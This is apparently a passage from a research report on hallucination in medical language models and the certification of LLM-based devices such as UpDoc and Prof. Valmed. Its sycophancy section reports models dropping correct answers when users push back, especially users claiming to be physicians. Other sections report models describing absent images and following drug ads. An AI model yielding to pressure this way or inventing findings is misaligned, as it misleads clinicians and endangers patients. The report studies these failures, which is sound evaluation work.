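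The best-known experiment of this kind is an older one, which Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York published in *Communications Medicine* in August 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, they wrote fictional patient scenarios, each with one made-up disease, symptom or test. The team ran each of the 300 scenarios on six models under three conditions: the default settings, a one-line warning that the information might be inaccurate, and a lower temperature. That gives 5,400 outputs, the total that *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) reports.

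An answer counted as a hallucination if it endorsed the invented detail, elaborated on it or treated it as real. Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025) reports that GPT-4o had the lowest hallucination rate, 53% at the default settings, and a distilled version of DeepSeek had the highest, at more than 80%. The warning reduced GPT-4o's rate to 23% and the average across all six models from 66% to 44%.

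Lowering the temperature made no real difference. If the most probable continuation describes an invented syndrome as real, a lower temperature only makes the model more likely to produce it.

A warning might also lead a model to flag true details as doubtful, and many real syndromes have names that sound made up. Omar and colleagues could not measure this because every scenario contained a falsehood. *Known Good, Known Bad* proposes a better design for laboratory data, which pairs each altered record with a verified original so that testers can count false alarms as well as missed errors. Omar's scoring was also lenient in passing answers that ignored the invented term, although a doctor who had mistyped the name of a test would want to know.

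*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of such studies, classes the test as unlike real practice because the researchers misrepresented facts on purpose. This is a fair objection to reading 66% as the error rate in a clinic, since doctors seldom ask about diseases that do not exist. But false details do get into records. Whisper's "Hyperactivated Antibiotics" is the kind of term that Omar and colleagues planted, and a hospital could easily feed a scribe's notes to a second program that suggests diagnoses.

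Falsehoods can also come from published sources. OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026) describes how Swedish researchers invented an eye disease, "bixonimania", and put fake papers about it online. ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot later presented it as real. Retrieval would not prevent this error if the collection included the fake papers.

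Omar and colleagues published a larger study in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes tests with realistic hospital notes and health discussions from social media. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that, in a test of 20 models, false claims in doctors' discharge notes misled the software more often than those in social media conversations. Larger models tended to do better, with exceptions, according to *accessing llm vulnerability to medical misinformation*. A clinical product is particularly exposed to this weakness because most of its input looks like a discharge note.

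Warnings continue to help newer models. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports another Mount Sinai-led experiment, in which brief reminders reduced potentially harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1% and helped 19 of the 20 models. Because about one in ten choices was still potentially harmful, a maker could count a reminder as one of several risk controls, but not as sufficient by itself.

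### Pressure from the user

A model can also give a correct answer and then abandon it. Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) call this medical sycophancy in *Why LLMs Give In*. They tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, in 1.2 million trials. They used 500 questions based on US government health websites, each paired with a false claim that a physician had checked for plausibility. Depending on the trial, the user made the false claim in the first message or only after the model had answered correctly.

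| Model | Reasoning model | Gave in when the claim came first | Gave in after a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Yes | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | Yes | 0.2% | 2.7% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | No | 4.4% | 8.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | No | 2.8% | 9.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B | Yes | 4.5% | 14.1% |

Reasoning models had both the best and the worst results after a challenge. Models were more likely to give in when their written reasoning questioned their earlier answer, so a step that usually helps a model find its mistakes can also lead it away from a correct answer. GPT-OSS-120B judged all the trials, including its own, which might have raised its score slightly, although its verdicts agreed closely with human ones on a sample.

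Users who claimed to be physicians got a model to reverse a correct answer 9.0% of the time, compared with 5.1% for laypeople, which is a problem for products meant for clinicians. Putting the verified answer in the model's instructions, as a retrieval system might, reduced the overall reversal rate after a challenge only from 7.8% to 6.3%. A certifier who tested such a product with single questions would miss most of these errors.

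### What step-by-step reasoning improves

*Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models* (2025), by Yubin Kim and colleagues, provides the most favourable evidence for reasoning. It defines a medical hallucination as output that is false, illogical or unsupported by clinical evidence in a way that could alter a decision. Its error types include wrong facts, outdated references, spurious correlations, invented sources or guidelines, and incomplete chains of reasoning. Other taxonomies classify errors differently, which makes hallucination rates hard to compare across studies. For example, *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* uses seven categories, one of which is failure to follow instructions.

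Kim and colleagues tested 11 models on seven tasks, with and without a prompt to reason step by step. The prompt significantly reduced hallucinations in 86% of comparisons. With it, the share of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers that were free of hallucination rose from 87.6% to more than 97%. Physicians attributed 64% to 72% of the remaining errors to faulty reasoning about causes or the order of events rather than to missing knowledge. For example, a model might name a drug as the cause of a rash that appeared before the patient started taking it.

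General-purpose models gave a median of 76.6% hallucination-free answers, compared with 51.3% for models specialised for medicine. On a different benchmark, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities* that specialist models were better at diagnosis and general-purpose models were better at decision support and dialogue. The results may differ because the tasks and models differed. A maker would have to test both kinds of model on the intended use.

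A 2025 comparison of five models in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* found more mixed results. In *Evaluating the Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models for Medical Coding*, Naliyatthaliyazchayil, Muthyala and colleagues removed the diagnosis from the discharge summaries of 300 patients from a Boston hospital. They then asked each model to name the main diagnosis, give its code in ICD-9 (an older version of the international classification of diseases), and rate the patient's risk of readmission as low, medium or high.

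| Model | Reasoning model | Diagnosis | ICD-9 code | Readmission risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | Yes | 90% | 45% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 85% | 40% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 | No | 85% | 43% | 41% |
| ChatGPT-4 | No | 85% | 41% | 33% |
| Gemini 1.5 | No | 79% | 15% | 41% |

None of the differences between models reached statistical significance, but the main test could not have produced a significant result. It compared three numbers per model, one for each task, and with three pairs the smallest p-value such a test can produce is 2 × (1/2)^3 = 0.25, above the usual threshold of 0.05. With 300 patients, a 30-point gap in predicting readmission is far too large to be chance.

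The size of that gap is also misleading because the reasoning models' advantage probably came from the most common risk level. Half the patients had only one hospital admission, so under the study's cut-offs a program that labelled everyone low risk would have been right at least half the time, more often than any of the three ordinary models. On the F1 score, which here weighted the three risk levels equally, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.42 and Llama 3.1 scored 0.41.

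The diagnosis scores are also uncertain, because a language model marked an answer correct if its text was similar enough to the recorded diagnosis, and some wrong diagnoses with similar names may have passed. Each model answered each case only once, so its consistency is unknown. The reasoning models also wrote much longer explanations, with o3 averaging 713 words per diagnosis and the ordinary models 70. A busy clinician is unlikely to read ten times as much text with the same care.

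Other studies also find that reasoning helps with diagnosis but does not reliably prevent hallucination. In *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, two reasoning models did better than their general-purpose counterparts on diagnosis. But *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology*, which asked models to find the causes of safety incidents, reports hallucinations in 61% of cases for o3 and 11% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both reasoning models, and in 32% for GPT-4o.

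The poor ICD-9 scores fit the earlier account of arbitrary facts, because a code, like a birthday, cannot be worked out. Models do better when they are given the information. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* describes a system that checked 213 prescriptions with and without added drug information. Hallucinations affected 19.7% of prescriptions without it and 4.7% with it. Eight of the ten remaining errors concerned drug interactions, mostly where a patient took several drugs and the model had to combine information from their package inserts.

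### Diagnosis one step at a time

Most of these tests give the model all the relevant facts at once, whereas a doctor has to find them. Microsoft's study of its system MAI-DxO, published in *Science* in October 2026, comes closer to testing that search for facts. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO made the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

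Microsoft introduced the method in a 2025 preprint. The doctor or AI first sees a short summary, such as a patient's age and main complaint, and at each step can ask a question, order a test or commit to a diagnosis. A language model acting as gatekeeper holds the full case file and reveals a finding only on request. If the doctor or AI orders a test that the original doctors never ran, the gatekeeper makes up a result consistent with the case. Each test has a price. Another language model compares the final diagnosis with the published one.

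MAI-DxO has a language model play several roles. One keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, another chooses tests, a third argues against the leading diagnosis, and others track the cost and check the work. Most of the accuracy came from the underlying reasoning model, o3, which alone was right in about 79% of cases in the preprint. The added roles raised that figure only slightly but reduced the average cost of tests from about $7,850 to $2,400.

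Physicians in the preprint had no reference materials and were right only 20% of the time. Physicians in the *Science* study could use them, and the AI still did much better, which is strong evidence that current AI is better than physicians at diagnosing from written findings.

The simulation leaves out much of what happens in a clinic. The gatekeeper answers in clear medical language, while real patients forget symptoms, mention them late or describe them badly. Nobody has to examine an abdomen or notice that a patient looks ill. Generalists would normally refer such hard cases to a specialist. Published cases also nearly always end in a definite and often rare disease, so they are a poor guide to how often a system would send healthy people for unnecessary tests. The emergency cases address some of these problems, though their patients were still simulated. A certifier would also have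 to consider that 80% accuracy means one diagnosis in five was wrong.

### HealthBench and the worst answer

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025 to test language models on 5,000 whole conversations. A group of 262 physicians wrote separate criteria for each one. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and a language model checks which ones an answer meets. The score is the points earned, including negative ones, divided by the maximum possible.

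Suppose a user describes chest pain. Telling the user to call an ambulance earns 10 points, asking about current medicines earns 5, and giving a wrong dose of aspirin loses 8. An answer that does all three gets (10 + 5 − 8)/15, or 47%, while one that only advises calling an ambulance gets 67%. The penalty works as intended here, but in a conversation with many positive criteria, an answer with the same wrong dose could still score above 80%. A certifier would therefore need to see the serious errors separately.

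In the original results o3 scored 60% and GPT-4o 32%. OpenAI also published a worst-case measure, worst-at-k. If a model answers the same conversation k times with scores s_1 to s_k, the measure is the expected value of the lowest score, averaged over all conversations:

worst-at-k = E[min(s_1, ..., s_k)]

A model that usually scores 0.8 on a conversation but scores 0.2 one time in ten averages 0.74. The chance that at least one of 16 answers scores 0.2 is 1 − 0.9^16, or about 81%, so the model's worst-at-16 score, the expected lowest score among 16 answers, is about 0.31. When OpenAI used this measure, o3's score dropped by about a third. The measure serves the same purpose as the 16-answer rule in Humanity's First Exam. It suits certification better than an average does because each patient receives one answer, not an average of several.

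OpenAI also had physicians write their own answers, and those who worked without AI scored well below the leading models. This gap is weaker evidence than it may seem, because doctors write short replies and the criteria reward completeness. Physicians who started from a model's answer could improve it if it came from the 2024 models, but not if it came from the April 2025 models.

### Members of the public

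In a randomised trial published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 members of the public in the UK descriptions of medical situations and asked them what condition might be responsible and what kind of care to seek. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% and 44.2% of cases, respectively. They were worse than the control group at naming conditions and no better at choosing care.

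The conversations suggest why. Users often left out important symptoms, and when a model did mention the right condition, many failed to pick it out among the other suggestions. Small differences in wording also mattered. When two people described symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in similar terms, the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues also tried replacing the human users with language models, but these simulated patients got better results than real people and so were a poor substitute in testing.

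The three models are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. But Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) reports that ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched for the public in January 2026, may fail to direct users to emergency care in a significant number of serious cases. A certifier would need to see a trial with lay users before approving a product for them, because a model's score when tested alone is weak evidence of how well they will do with it.

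Doctors can also fail to benefit from a model that outperforms them. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with conventional resources only. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the group without it.

### Comparison with the average doctor

Doctors make mistakes too, so it seems unreasonable to demand that AI make none. Hardeep Singh and colleagues estimated in 2014 that about one in 20 US adults experiences a diagnostic error in outpatient care each year. On this argument, an AI that errs less often than the average doctor would prevent harm, and a regulator who held it back until it was perfect would be responsible for the errors doctors made in the meantime. NOHARM offers some support for this argument. In its first version, the best models scored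 about ten points higher on safety than generalist physicians, which makes the rates of severe harm look less alarming.

The argument works only if the comparison matches the intended use. A patient who would otherwise see a specialist gains nothing from a product that only beats a generalist, while someone with no access to a doctor might benefit from a weaker product. The FDA has proposed its own comparators. The trials by Bean and Goh showed that a model's lead over doctors can disappear once a person has to use it, so the relevant error rate is that of the person using the product.

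Even if models and doctors make errors at the same rate, the kinds of error may differ. In *MIRAGE* (2026), researchers asked models about medical images without supplying any. Gemini 2.5 Pro described small haemorrhages and other signs of diabetic eye disease in a missing photograph, and GPT-5 identified kidney tissue on a missing slide. A doctor who received no slide would ask for it. Hospitals have safeguards against common human mistakes, such as requiring a second signature on certain drug orders, but few have a procedure for handling a confident report on an image that was not supplied.

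AI errors may also repeat across many patients. Suppose doctors miss a certain disease in 5% of patients and an AI misses it in 3%. If two doctors' errors were independent, both would miss it in 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of patients. The same AI, asked again, might miss nearly all of the same 3%, since its errors tend to repeat. A second doctor's opinion helps less than this calculation implies, because some cases are hard for everyone and the second doctor often reads the first one's notes.

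Different AI models can also make the same errors. Allaf and Ozcan found that serious errors clustered strongly by question, with several models failing on the same ones, though the study's coding rules explain some of this. Ping and colleagues likewise found that the rate of sycophancy varied more between questions than between models. Commercial influence could spread across models in the same way, whereas drug companies have to persuade doctors one at a time. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes a test of 12 models in which a clearly labelled advertisement raised the share of responses choosing the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%.

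When a model repeats an error across patients, its maker can correct it for all of them at once, which is impossible with doctors. But someone has to notice the error first, and clinicians who review the model's fluent text tend to miss mistakes. An error that affects one consultation in 10,000 would occur twice a year in a clinic with 20,000 visits a year, and the staff would have little reason to connect the two cases. Across 500 such clinics it would affect 1,000 patients a year, but only a maker or regulator that pooled the reports would see the pattern.

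## UpDoc and Prof. Valmed, two certified products

Despite these error rates, a few makers have obtained certification for medical products that contain a language model. The American company UpDoc did so by keeping the model out of the clinical decision. In its diabetes app, the model talks to the patient and conventional software calculates the insulin dose. The model in the German product Prof. Valmed has a larger role. It writes clinical answers for doctors, but must work from a chosen collection of medical documents.

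### What the FDA cleared

The FDA cleared UpDoc through the 510(k) pathway on 23 December 2025, 85 days after receiving the application. The FDA's database lists it as a drug dose calculator, a class II device. UpDoc is intended to give insulin instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes. It is available only by prescription, and each patient's doctor or another trained clinician decides the treatment plan.

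FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes a web portal for clinicians, an app for patients and a cloud application that connects them. In the portal, the doctor chooses the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target blood glucose range and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient then reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and the insulin taken. The cloud application consists of a Conversation Service (also called the UpDoc Agent), which collects this information, and a Clinical Service. The dosing logic is deterministic, so the same plan and data always produce the same dose.

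The predicate was the d-Nav System, an older insulin calculator from Hygieia. Along with the clearance letter, FDA (2025) published UpDoc's own comparison of the two products.

| | d-Nav | UpDoc |
|---|---|---|
| Data entry | Keypad or linked glucose meter | Keypad, linked device, chat or voice |
| Largest single change in dose | 20%, or just under 30% for increases in some plans | 20%, unless the doctor sets another limit |
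| Dose increases | At most once a week | Every 3 to 10 days, as the doctor decides |
| Dose decreases | Daily | Daily, but repeated decreases trigger a review by the doctor |
| Symptoms | Not collected | Some change the dose or lock the app |

UpDoc is a little more permissive than d-Nav about increases and more cautious about symptoms. If a patient reports a symptom that the treatment plan does not cover, the app locks and advises the patient to seek medical attention.

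The FDA's summary lists clinical studies as "not applicable", and UpDoc's summary confirms that the company did no clinical testing for the application. UpDoc submitted software tests, cybersecurity tests and studies in which patients and clinicians tried the critical tasks. Because a wrong insulin dose can cause serious injury, the software documentation had to meet the requirements for a "major level of concern", the highest level in the FDA guidance that the reviewers applied.

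Relying on comparison is easier to defend for the dosing rules than for the conversation. In a randomised trial of 181 patients, published by Richard Bergenstal and colleagues in *The Lancet* in 2019, average blood sugar improved more with d-Nav than without it. But those patients did not talk to a language model. UpDoc's founders ran a trial at Stanford in which 32 patients adjusted their insulin with either a voice assistant or ordinary care. The voice group reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, while most of the other group had not reached it after eight weeks. That trial ended in December 2022, before GPT-4 came out, so it supports the idea of adjusting insulin by voice but does not show how often a current model would record a patient's words incorrectly.

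Neither summary contains the words "language model". Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), an analysis by a consultancy that helps device makers obtain clearance, cites 2024 news reports that UpDoc used GPT-4 and Google's MedLM. The FDA's public record does not identify the cleared version's model, instructions or temperature setting.

### A 100% pass rate

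The FDA also approved a predetermined change control plan. It allows UpDoc, for example, to add newly approved insulins, change the default glucose range, support mealtime dosing, redesign its screens, translate them into Spanish or Mandarin, and accept existing kinds of data through new channels. Before each release, all automated tests must pass. Data imported from a new source must match manually entered values exactly, with no unit conversion errors, and the dosing logic must remain deterministic.

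These requirements suit a calculator. An engineer can test every branch of a dosing rule, and a single failure reveals a fault that the company can fix. For the part that interprets speech, a 100% pass rate means little without the number of tests, which neither summary gives. By the rule of three, 100 spoken readings without an error would still be compatible with a true error rate of about one in 33.

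None of the categories in the plan covers replacing the language model. If UpDoc replaces its model, it has to determine under its ordinary change procedures whether it needs a new submission. It can do that only for changes it knows about, and companies that host models sometimes alter them without notice.

### One glucose reading

The patient and dosing rule in this example are invented, but both fit within the cleared functions. A doctor prescribes 20 units of long-acting insulin a day, with a target of 80 to 130 milligrams of glucose per decilitre of blood before breakfast. If the average of the last three morning readings is above 130, the dose goes up by two units. The patient's last two readings were 124 and 128. This morning the meter shows 115, and the patient tells the app "one fifteen".

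Innolitics infers from UpDoc's patents what probably happens next. Speech recognition and a language model turn the patient's words into structured data: a glucose value of 115, measured before breakfast, with no symptoms. Software checks the format and passes the data to the Clinical Service, which calculates

(124 + 128 + 115) / 3 ≈ 122

and leaves the dose at 20 units. The app then gives the patient the instruction.

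If the recogniser turns "one fifteen" into 150, the average becomes 134. The Clinical Service then correctly applies the doctor's rule to the wrong average and raises the dose to 22 units. A check for impossible values would not catch the error, because 150 is an ordinary reading for someone with diabetes. Determinism would not help either, because the service would give the same wrong dose every time it received the same readings.

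The 20% limit keeps any single mistake small, and one extra step of two units would probably do little harm, but repeated mistakes could do more. Four consecutive 20% increases would double the dose (1.2^4 ≈ 2.07), and a plan that allowed an increase every three days would permit this in under two weeks. The doctor's maximum dose would eventually stop the rise.

A missed low reading is more dangerous. If the patient says "sixty" and the app records 160, the average rises to 137 and the dose goes up, although the patient's blood glucose is already too low. The app would also omit its usual instruction to eat something sweet.

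Errors can enter in other ways too:

- **Timing.** The patient measures after breakfast, when glucose is naturally higher, and the model files the reading as a fasting one.
- **Symptoms.** The patient mentions feeling "a bit shaky", a common sign of low blood sugar, and the model records no symptoms. The lock that should prevent an increase never engages.
- **Insulin taken.** The patient says "I meant to take it last night", and the model records the dose as taken. The high reading that follows then looks like evidence that the dose is too low.
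- **The reply.** The Clinical Service returns 20 units, but a model that words the answer freely could state another number. A fixed template would remove this risk.

Innolitics concludes that the main danger in such a design is the model passing on wrong facts, rather than inventing a dose. That seems right, and it makes the problem easier to test than most in medicine. A spoken glucose reading has one correct transcription, so a computer can check the transcripts of thousands of recordings from patients with different accents and background noise. The maker can also avoid the error altogether for patients with a connected meter, because they don't need to speak the reading. For the others, the app could show the recorded value in large figures and ask for confirmation, although some patients would soon confirm without looking.

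The required accuracy is still high. If 10,000 patients each spoke one reading a day and the app recorded one in 1,000 incorrectly, it would record about ten wrong readings a day. ISO 14971 would require the maker to estimate how many of those lead to a wrong dose, and how many of the wrong doses cause harm.

### Has the FDA authorised a generative AI device?

Six months after the clearance, UpDoc (2026) announced it as the first for medical software "that uses patient-facing large language models". *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*, by the law firm McGuireWoods, attributed the word "first" to the company but treated the clearance as a precedent for others. In September, however, a spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none enabled by generative AI. The same article quotes UpDoc's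 chief executive and describes the company's product as agentic AI.

Both statements can be true if the FDA's definition excludes UpDoc. FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a discussion document for an advisory committee, reserves the term "generative AI-enabled device" for devices in which generative AI is "integral to the device's output or functionality". Fixed rules calculate UpDoc's output, an insulin instruction, and a patient can enter all the data by keypad and receive the same dose. On this reading, UpDoc contains generative AI but is not a generative AI-enabled device.

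The FDA has not publicly applied this definition to UpDoc, and one could argue instead that the model is essential. Voice and chat are the most obvious differences between UpDoc and its predicate, and when a patient uses them, the number that the model extracts determines the dose. A mistake by the model can therefore change the treatment.

Innolitics suggested in June that the announcement might refer to a newer clearance not yet in the public database, but the law firms McGuireWoods and Steptoe both link it to the December clearance. A newer clearance would still conflict with the September statement, so the definition is the more likely explanation for the contradiction.

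The public record of UpDoc's clearance contains no hallucination rate and no limit for one, so other makers cannot learn from it how accurate a patient-facing model has to be. It does show that a conversational product can get 510(k) clearance if the clinical decision comes from the doctor's plan and a conventional calculator. A product whose model determined the dose would have a much weaker claim to equivalence with d-Nav.

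UpDoc's announcement also describes a platform that adjusts medications, arranges laboratory tests and coordinates care teams, whereas the FDA's clearance summary covers only insulin instructions for one disease. Steptoe expects later applicants to let the model make a little more of the decision each time. In September 2026, UpDoc announced that ARPA-H, the US government's agency for ambitious health research, had selected it to lead development of an autonomous clinical AI, in an initiative that Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia have joined.

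### Prof. Valmed and its database

Doctors can type questions about diagnosis and treatment into Prof. Valmed in ordinary language and receive written answers with references. VDE, the German technology association that helped with the certification, announced in April 2025 that a notified body had certified Prof. Valmed in class IIb (*Medical co-pilot*, 2025). According to heise online's *Clinical co-pilot receives first approval for Class IIb medical device*, that class also includes ventilators and infusion pumps.

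Under the EU's device regulation, software belongs in class IIb if a decision based on it could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health. A wrong answer about treatment could contribute to a death, which would suggest class III, but under EU guidance the class also depends on how directly the software determines care. A product that only guides a doctor's decision can remain in class IIb even when the patient is critically ill.

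The product relies on retrieval from a collection of 2.5 million guidelines, handbooks, regulatory documents and other medical texts, according to Hardian Health's *World's First Regulatory Clearance for a Large Language Model Medical Device*, a consultancy's account of a webinar with the founders. The founders also connected it to PubMed, the main index of medical research, and to Cochrane's systematic reviews. The language model is GPT-4, which co-founder Heinz Wiendl says is used for its ability to converse and combine information, "not for the quality of the documents".

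A typical retrieval system works in four steps. Before anyone asks a question, software cuts the documents into passages and converts each passage into a long list of numbers, called a vector, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. When a question arrives, the system converts it in the same way. It then compares the question's vector q with each passage's vector d, often by the cosine of the angle between them:

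similarity = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

Finally, it puts the most similar passages, perhaps ten, into the model's input with an instruction to answer from them and cite them.

This prevents some errors almost completely. If the software accepts only the reference numbers of retrieved passages, the model cannot cite an article that does not exist. The maker can remove a withdrawn guideline from the collection, which is far easier than removing it from a trained model. Retrieval also supplies rare facts that the model may never have learned. If no passage is similar enough to a question, the question probably lies outside the collection, and the system can decline to answer. The founders recommend that the system say "I don't know" when the answer is uncertain, though models still tend to guess when a search finds nothing useful.

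### Errors that retrieval leaves

A doctor might ask whether to start metformin, a common diabetes drug, in a patient whose kidneys filter 38 millilitres of blood a minute. US prescribing advice is not to start the drug when the rate is between 30 and 45, to reassess it if the rate falls below 45 in a patient already taking it, and to stop it below 30. All the answers in this table are invented.

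| Error | What happens | Would opening the reference reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong passage | The search finds the advice for patients already taking metformin, and the answer says the doctor may use it with caution. | Only if the doctor notices that the passage concerns other patients |
| Misread passage | The search finds the right advice, but the model reports only the limit of 30 and says the patient can start. | Yes |
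| Unsupported citation | The model correctly advises against starting, but cites a review of metformin and weight loss. | Yes, though the advice itself is right |

An answer based on the wrong passage is the hardest of these errors to catch. It agrees with its source, so a program that checks faithfulness will accept it. A doctor who opens the reference finds a real guideline with matching text and may become more confident in the mistake.

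Small failure rates also add up. If the search finds the right passage 95% of the time, the model reads it correctly 97% of the time and the citation is right 98% of the time, and if these failures are independent, then

0.95 × 0.97 × 0.98 ≈ 0.90

so one answer in ten contains at least one of the errors. A maker therefore needs to measure each step separately as well as the final answer, because improving the model does nothing for a poor search.

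Measured rates vary widely. In a 2025 study, Hyunjae Kim and colleagues had 18 medical experts examine retrieval for 200 questions. Only 22% of the passages in the top 16 search results were relevant, and adding retrieval sometimes made the answers slightly less accurate. In another study that year, Kevin Wu and colleagues at Stanford found that when GPT-4o searched the web, about 30% of its individual statements were not supported by the sources it cited, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. Unsupported statements may still be true, and a curated collection should do better than the open web. Both studies used models that are now old.

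More recent figures are lower but come from narrower tasks. Hallucinations affected nearly 5% of prescriptions in the checking system described earlier, even after it was given drug information. They also affected about 9% of GPT-5.5's summaries on Vectara's test, which involves no search. None of these figures is an error rate for Prof. Valmed, which has its own collection and search software. But they suggest that a reference beside each statement is weak evidence that the statement is true until someone has measured how often the references match the statements.

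### The clinical evidence for Prof. Valmed

The founders told Hardian Health that they had tested the product in three phases. First, they asked it hundreds of questions several times each to see whether the answers were consistent. Next, they compared it with board-certified specialists in several fields. Finally, medical professionals ranging from general practitioners to specialists used it. The tests covered about 900 questions and produced a "safety index" of 0.26, which Hardian Health interprets as a very low risk of harm to someone who followed the advice directly.

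That index is hard to use because Hardian Health gives neither its scale nor its formula. A score of 0.26 would be alarming on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher means more harm, so the scale is presumably different. The number of questions is more informative. If all 900 answers had been free of dangerous errors, the rule of three would put the rate of such errors below one in 300. For any one of the ten specialties, with 90 questions each, the bound would be only one in 30. Repeating a question shows whether the answer is stable but does little to tighten either bound.

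The people describing the evidence also had an interest in the result. VDE helped to plan the certification, and a testing organisation that it co-founded developed the software for the company. The notified body, MDC, was independent and will have seen far more of the evidence than the public has. The process took 18 months and thousands of pages of documentation. Chief executive Vera Rödel said the company had to convince the assessors that its method made sense, since they had no earlier example to follow.

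The founders openly classed GPT-4 as "software of unknown provenance" under IEC 62304, so the company must show that its own checks limit the effects of the model's errors. The classification also ties the evidence to a model from 2023. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes, but the company could not assume that the old test results applied to it.

### Tandem's coding assistant

Tandem Health, a Swedish company that sells an AI scribe, has a certificate in the lower class IIa for a more limited product. The company's *Tandems Coding Assistant is now MDR Class IIa certified* describes an assistant that suggests diagnosis and procedure codes alongside the scribe's note. The clinician selects the relevant codes, and the software transfers them to the patient's record. The company calls the assistant the second product based on a language model to receive a class II certificate.

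Tandem Health accepts that the device rules apply to its code suggestions because the next clinician may base treatment on a diagnosis in the record. Ordinary software can check each suggestion against the official list and block any code that does not exist, but it cannot tell whether a genuine code fits the patient. Older models often chose the wrong code even when they had identified the diagnosis, so catching wrong codes depends largely on how carefully clinicians read the suggestions. The company also wants to keep releasing improvements daily, so it will have to retest quickly and recognise which changes its notified body must review.

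### The EU AI Act

Prof. Valmed and Tandem's assistant both count as high-risk systems under the EU AI Act because they are AI medical devices that need assessment by a notified body. Heise online notes that assessors still judge such devices mainly under the device regulation. Class I products that makers certify themselves generally fall outside the high-risk category, which gives companies another reason to keep a product's intended use modest.

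The high-risk duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act, which became law in 2024, originally scheduled them to start on 2 August 2027. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to postpone that date to 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market will broadly be exempt until their makers change the design significantly.

Many of the duties resemble what device makers already do, such as managing risks throughout the product's life, keeping technical records, and designing the product so that a person can oversee it. The Act adds requirements for the quality of training and test data and for automatic logs of the system's operation. Makers must also state the product's accuracy, and the metrics used to assess it, in the instructions for use. A safety index alone would hardly satisfy that requirement, so hospitals may eventually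 be able to compare the error rates of competing products. The Act lets makers plan certain changes in advance, much as the FDA does, if they include them in the original assessment.

Some other parts of the Act are already in force. Since August 2025, companies that supply general-purpose models have had to give technical information to businesses that build products on them, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine suppliers that do not. This could help device makers understand the models they rent somewhat better, although the supplier does not have to prove that the model is safe for medicine. Since August 2026, makers of chatbots have also had to make sure users know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious.

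The high-risk duties may change again before they take effect. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of these duties would not apply directly, and leaving any specific requirements for AI to later rules under device law.

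## Regulators' plans to examine AI as clinicians are examined

UpDoc and Prof. Valmed were certified without any published standard for how accurate a language model has to be. In August 2026 the FDA described one way it might set such a standard. A medical product that uses generative AI would take something like a licensing exam, followed by a period of realistic practice, as a new doctor does.

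The FDA presented the idea in a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. According to the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, changes no policy and sets no expectations about the evidence makers must submit. The agency also left open whether it has the legal power to do everything it describes. Formal guidance may be years away. According to a law firm's briefing, Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the key guidance only years later, making policy one product at a time in between.

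### From an advisory meeting to an exam

The paper grew out of a meeting in November 2024, when the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, met for the first time and discussed generative AI. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported that some members thought manufacturers or health systems should be responsible for these products, while some questioned whether the FDA should be involved at all, since it does not regulate the practice of medicine. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI*, reported that the device makers' association AdvaMed considered the agency's existing powers sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted new pathways.

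FDA scientists were meanwhile working on how to test such products. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (Garcia and Sidulova, 2025) sorts the options into benchmarks, human review and review by another model, which differ in rigor, practicality and scale. FDA slides describe research on a narrower check of whether the findings in an AI-written report also appear in a reference report. This catches invented findings, but to catch omissions a tester would also have to check whether the reference report's findings appear in the AI-written one.

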